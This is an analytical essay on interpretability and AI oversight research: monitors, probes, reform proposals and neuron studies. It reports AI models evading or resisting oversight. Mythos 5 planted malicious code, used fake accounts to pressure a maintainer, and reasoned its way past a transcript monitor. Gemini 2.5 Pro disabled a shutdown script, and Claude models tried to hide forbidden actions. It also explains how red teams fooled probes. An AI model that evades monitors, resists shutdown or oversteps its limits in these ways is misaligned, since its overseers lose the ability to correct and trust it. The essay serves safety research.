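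Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, including the chain of thought, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor the same actions, it flagged about 50 per cent. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who read a competent argument for a wrong answer were misled in the same way. But removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor would have caught the unreleased research model's incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm it had done.

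Monitors based on activations are attractive because a model cannot evade them just by writing misleading text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's growing need for such monitors as its models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The company now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating activations into text, but its interpretability team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

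OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers. The first layer consists of activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation before people respond.

A first layer can be useful without being very accurate. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 tasks are harmful. If a probe catches 99 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless tasks, it raises 4,995 false alarms, too many for it to be useful alone. A reviewing model could then read only the flagged tasks. If it catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, about 139 alarms remain, of which 89 are real. Without the probe, the same reviewer would have to read all 100,000 tasks and would raise 1,089 alarms to catch 90 harmful ones.

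As before, the calculation assumes that the two layers make unrelated mistakes and that the probe performs as well in use as in tests. If later layers examine only what the probe passes on, they cannot catch what it missed. The double negatives in AISI's game show how easily a probe can respond to the wrong thing.

### Who checks the companies

Most of the evidence about real models comes from the companies that built them. These companies choose which investigations to publish and which tools to mention, and they sell the models they are assessing. Anthropic's assessment is unusually frank, and the company released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, but outsiders cannot repeat the interpretability work without the model's activations.

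Anthropic and AISI separately investigated the same incident. In July 2026, during AISI security tests that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI published its own findings on the same day in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which recreated the exercise in simulation and studied the model's actions, reasoning and answers to questions.

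Järviniemi and colleagues found the same pattern of invalid arguments for treating people as simulated. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

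Anthropic's account is more credible because an outside body reached much the same conclusion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two still disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Researchers with access to the models' internals could help settle this by suppressing the models' recognition of a test and running it again, as in the experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

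Other checks are in preparation. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry into its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect a rogue model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) announces a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it would do such work itself, but it is hard to see how else anyone could verify a monitoring system that runs entirely within a company.

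Such access can lapse. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

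## How research effort is spent, and proposals to redirect it

Researchers working on explainable AI spend most of their effort inventing methods, and much less deciding what the methods should achieve or checking whether they achieve it. To measure the imbalance, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024 in their sample.

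| What the paper contains | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A practical benefit, demonstrated or discussed | 76% |
| A test of faithfulness, by the paper's own account | 56% |
| A new way of evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal definition of what an explanation should achieve | 11% |

About a fifth of the papers emphasised theory, but most of that theory dealt with side issues.

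The small percentages are less certain than they look. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). So few checks leave a plausible range of 70 to 96 per cent for the true rate of agreement. If the model were wrong 12 per cent of the time on every question, it would report definitions in 12 per cent of papers even if no paper had one. The 11 per cent figure is therefore best taken to mean "few". Errors on this scale are too small to explain the gap between 77 and 11 per cent.

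The number of user studies is also low partly because the researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19 per cent of the papers, and some of that work has no users to study. For example, researchers can test whether a probe blocks harmful requests without a user study.

The second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, with 24 users, who named 16 different techniques for it. Eighteen people said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen checked their explanations by comparing them with what experts already knew, a test that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

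Yet 26 of the 34 respondents (76.5 per cent) said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven of the 26 said the methods helped without knowing how to check the explanations. They may have been right, since a developer can see that an explanation helped if it leads her to a mislabelled column in her data. But 20 respondents had used explanations to increase trust, and by that standard an explanation succeeds even if the model it leads users to trust is faulty. The sample is also small, and people who like explanations were probably more willing to answer questions about them.

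### Decide what an explanation is for

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have worked in the wrong order, building methods before settling what the methods were for. They want anyone who says a method is useful to specify what it explains and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They exempt research on models' internals that aims only at scientific understanding, and they don't want research to pause.

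Counterfactual explanations have a definition precise enough to criticise and improve. Such an explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, like the extra €10,000 of income that would have got Ana her loan. The smallest change might be one that nobody can make, such as being ten years younger, so researchers added the requirement that the change be feasible. The "concepts" that sparse autoencoders are supposed to find have no comparable definition, so nobody can say what the autoencoder's penalty for using many features should be, or what goes wrong in the explanation if it is set badly.

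Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose that researchers test their own metrics. Suppose a team believes that stable explanations help auditors. It would first give auditors explanations of varying stability and count the faults they found. If stability predicted how many faults they found, the team could use the stability score instead of running further experiments on that task. If not, it would drop the score.

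The main objection is that machine learning has seldom worked this way. Engineers worked out by trial and error how to train deep networks, and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those engineers could see their progress because better networks made fewer mistakes on the same test. Explanation research has no such test, so trial and error produces more methods without showing which ones are better.

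This reply is convincing as a diagnosis, but it is a stronger argument for better tests than for better definitions. Researchers have made the same appeal for clear goals and proper evaluation since at least 2017, and judging by the 77 per cent, few listened. To change that, Moshkovitz and colleagues want conference reviewers to treat a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. They acknowledge that perhaps no paper meets all five items on their proposed checklist.

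### Start from a safety problem

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar diagnosis. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues write that they never knew how much a smaller error mattered. They learned far more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks, including detecting harmful requests, where simple probes did better.

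The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, such as a model that hides its aims. It then looks for a "proxy task" on which researchers can clearly succeed or fail using today's models, such as finding an aim that someone else has planted. It tries the simplest tools first and develops a new method only if they fail. Researchers who want to explore without a task get about two weeks before they have to look for one.

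One of the team's investigations shows how much simple tools can do. While solving a series of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and never examined its activations. The chain of thought suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the mathematics, the model complied every time.

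Removing the supposed cause removed the behaviour, which is good evidence for the explanation. But the explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the added instruction. The method also depends on a chain of thought that reveals the cause, and newer models reveal less.

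The team's favourite example, which does involve activations, is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests by subtracting a direction from its activations. They had obtained that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the experiment to argue that partial understanding is enough for useful work.

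The DeepMind team thinks it unlikely that the direction itself encouraged misbehaviour. But it mentions that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from remarking on the test without making it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours at issue. The result therefore depends on which direction the researchers subtract, and they have only a partial understanding of the model to guide that choice.

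Nanda, who helped to found mechanistic interpretability, now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His team has published a milder position. It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would prefer additional researchers to pursue others.

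A commenter on the post made the strongest reply, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will pay off and asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind researchers concede that this might be true and that they disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They still expect the field to do too much of it, because researchers enjoy it.

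They also admit they find it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The available counts loosely fit their impression. Wiblin says hundreds of people work across all of mechanistic interpretability, up from a handful five years earlier, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research programmes, estimates that the pragmatic approach had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. But the two counts use different boundaries, and many of the remaining researchers may be doing neither pragmatic work nor full reverse-engineering.

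*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if it has to outperform methods that ignore the internals and need far fewer, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they improve understanding. The DeepMind team replies that a task can itself measure understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives people can test their explanation by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop it. This answers the objection if researchers choose their tasks well, but the team recognizes that it is easy to choose badly. A lie detector that responds only to sentences like "I should lie now" could get the top score on a benchmark and still miss every competent liar.

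### Work that pays off within 18 months

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. It had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme, which tried to break networks into readable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on some new basic science about how models think and how they generalise from training.

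Lindsey gives several reasons, most of which concern the models more than the methods. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. As for the methods, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well.

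The period of 6 to 18 months after the announcement runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Amodei's target, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, falls in the first half of that period. The team hasn't said it will meet the target. Its new priorities are more modest, since a tool can help explain one incident without detecting most problems.

Anthropic's researchers work more loosely than DeepMind's. By the DeepMind team's account, Lindsey's group usually starts from an interesting question, tries many tools and follows up on what it finds. It uses an objective task mainly at the end, to check the result. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The DeepMind researchers think this approach works partly because the group is among the first to examine each new Claude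 model, so almost anything it looks at is new. A university researcher who copied the approach on an old open model would be less likely to succeed.

When research horizons are short, urgent investigations may take people away from making the tools trustworthy. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training of Anthropic's activation verbalisers does not explicitly encourage faithful descriptions. Investigators can check individual descriptions by other means, but finding out when to believe such descriptions in general takes longer, and no single incident requires anyone to finish that work. The team's continued basic science may help, depending on how much of it continues when the next urgent investigation begins.

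### The case for reading neurons directly

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that full understanding was closer than most of the field believed. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and previously worked at OpenAI. His argument concerns neurons, the small units inside a network's layers. In a language model, each neuron computes one number for each token, then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer.

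Researchers largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. On this view, people need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

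Cammarata thinks that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for this. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that became the standard example, in which a car feature appeared to be spread across several neurons for dogs. He now says that nothing later in the network extracts that combination, so the dog neurons were not storing a car feature. He also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent.

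His figures for language models are rougher. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A seemingly random mixture of functions often develops gradually. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

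These numbers are much higher than in 2023, when a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, and the definition of "one job" may account for some too. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or three depends on how weak a response the researcher counts. Cammarata warns against taking the percentages as precise.

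His colleagues' technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports him. It reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at a time, and that people can describe them briefly and predict when they will respond. Some support also comes from outside the company, in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

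Critics accept parts of this but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. In that model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8 per cent) raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Allowing the same increase in loss, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total.

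This shows that a reader has more neurons to get through as models grow, not that individual neurons are hard to read. A full explanation of one token in a large model might be clear in every statement and still too long for anyone to use, much as Rudin's rule lists would be if extended to language.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. Compression makes concepts interfere with each other, so a network can tolerate it only in some places, and the residual stream needs it more than the neurons do. If this is right, clean neurons would help people follow a computation, but people would still have to separate the interfering concepts in the residual stream, which connects one layer's neurons to the next.

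Superposition was only one of the DeepMind team's reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering. Two other difficulties would remain even if each neuron represented a single concept. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Models also now work over many steps, with random choices at each step and results coming in from outside tools.

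There is still good reason for some researchers to keep working toward a complete account of a network. Such an account would include problems that nobody has thought of, which also worry safety researchers and can't be made into proxy tasks in advance. The DeepMind team asks only that ambitious work be judged by its results on tasks, as other work is, and Cammarata's work on neurons could be tested this way. An auditing game would show whether people who study neurons find planted aims more often than people who talk to the model.

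Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, has something to gain from optimism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Certify the outputs instead

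The most sweeping proposal is *Beyond Explainable AI*, which nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies signed in February 2026. In it, Afroogh and colleagues list thirteen faults in the field, including two paradoxes, and conclude that further attempts to reform the field might make matters worse.

Their central argument is that Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes with a second model applies to all of explainable AI, not only to high-stakes decisions. They define an explanation of a black box as a simpler model, or a set of importance scores, that stands in for it. Under this definition, every explanation is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful.

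One proposal is to have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it does well, instead of giving users explanations. A doctor could then rely on a diagnostic program because of its good record, without an explanation of how it works. The proposal also includes firmer scientific foundations for AI, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and faithful technical analysis of models for specialists.

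Certification is attractive because, in the experiments with volunteers, explanations often failed to help people notice wrong answers. But it is a behavioural test and has the weaknesses of one. It suits a program that reads x-rays, because patients' later histories show whether the program was right and the program cannot detect that it is being checked. It is much less suitable for an agent that can recognise tests, because the agent may behave differently during them.

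The argument also depends on the definition. When Ana's bank reruns its model with a different postcode, it learns something true about the decision without building a second model. Probes and experiments on a model's internals don't fit the definition well either, and the fourth part of the proposal allows for them. Afroogh and colleagues say they are criticising explanations meant to win users' trust and setting aside benefits such as debugging. Their proposal is therefore a smaller change for safety researchers than its title suggests.

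### Would other safety work do more good?

All these proposals assume that work on explanation deserves a large share of research effort. In November 2020, Andrew Critch, co-author of the ARCHES agenda, published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which compared research areas by how much they would help prevent human extinction. He gave interpretability one of the highest scores. He expected it to stop developers from misjudging their own systems, let people hold developers accountable before a system did harm, and perhaps help countries check that others were complying with an AI treaty. He also expected it to be far less neglected by 2030, as other people took up the work.

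The field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds, which bears out that last prediction and weakens the case for adding more, because each extra person usually makes less difference as a field grows. Results since 2020 have also favoured rival approaches. On AuditBench, the best tools for finding planted behaviours did not use the model's internals. A researcher could probably do more good by building realistic tests or limiting what AI agents can do than by devising another feature attribution technique.

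The treaties Critch hopes for also seem further away. Countries that distrust each other need an inspection method that works even when a model's makers are trying to defeat the inspection, but in the UK's sandbagging game, a small red team disrupted the probes with double negatives.

However, interpretability becomes more valuable as its alternatives get worse, and Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as a main reason the work is urgent now. The DeepMind team advises people to work where they have an advantage over others, and someone who has spent five years studying activations may be better placed to build a monitor than to design a treaty. This advantage is a stronger reason to redirect the field's current researchers than to recruit many more.

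### Help for AI development itself

People who learn why a model fails can use that knowledge to make it more capable. Critch and Krueger worried that good explanation tools would let engineers build more complex systems. Moshkovitz and colleagues say one drawback of opacity is that it can slow the development of reliable AI, but people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly may see that delay as a benefit.

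A project that the DeepMind team supervised shows how hard the two uses are to separate. Sometimes all the examples in a training set share a misleading cue that developers can't remove. The researchers found the directions in the model's activations that represented the cue and blocked them during training, so that the model learned the task without it. This method could stop a model from learning to behave well only when it detects signs of being in training. It would be just as useful to a company building a better product from flawed data.

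The effect of explainability research on the pace of AI is hard to estimate, but there are reasons to think it has been small. Simple methods have often beaten the elaborate ones, which leaves little for developers to exploit. In Cammarata's image model, engineering helped interpretability rather than the reverse, because changes introduced to help networks learn also made them easier to read. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests the effect could grow, although it isn't clear from the reported talks what OpenAI wanted the research for.

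Researchers have some control over how much their work improves oversight and how much it improves capabilities. A tool that detects concealment helps an overseer a lot and does little to make a model more capable, while one that shows which training examples are wasted does much more for capability than for oversight. It seems more useful to ask which kind of tool a project is likely to produce than whether interpretability as a whole is safe to pursue.

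### Partial understanding and false confidence

A tool that finds some problems may persuade people that it would have found the rest. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a hidden aim. In tests, its tool found 80 per cent of planted aims and never raised a false alarm, and it finds nothing in the new model. If it detects real aims equally well, the chance that the model has one falls to about 2 per cent. If it detects only 20 per cent of real aims, because these are spread more thinly through the network, the chance is still about 8 per cent. In that case, a company that releases models only when the chance is below 5 per cent would wrongly release this one if it relied on the 80 per cent detection rate.

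The danger is greatest with tools whose output reads well, such as verbalisers. Researchers can also be too impressed by a tool just because it looks inside the network. The DeepMind team used to think such methods were inherently more rigorous than reading a model's output, but no longer does. It now seeks rigour by trying to refute hypotheses and comparing several kinds of evidence.

Giving up on interpretability would not eliminate false confidence, because other methods create it too. Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0 per cent in the alignment tests could easily have created false confidence if researchers had not altered the model's activations.
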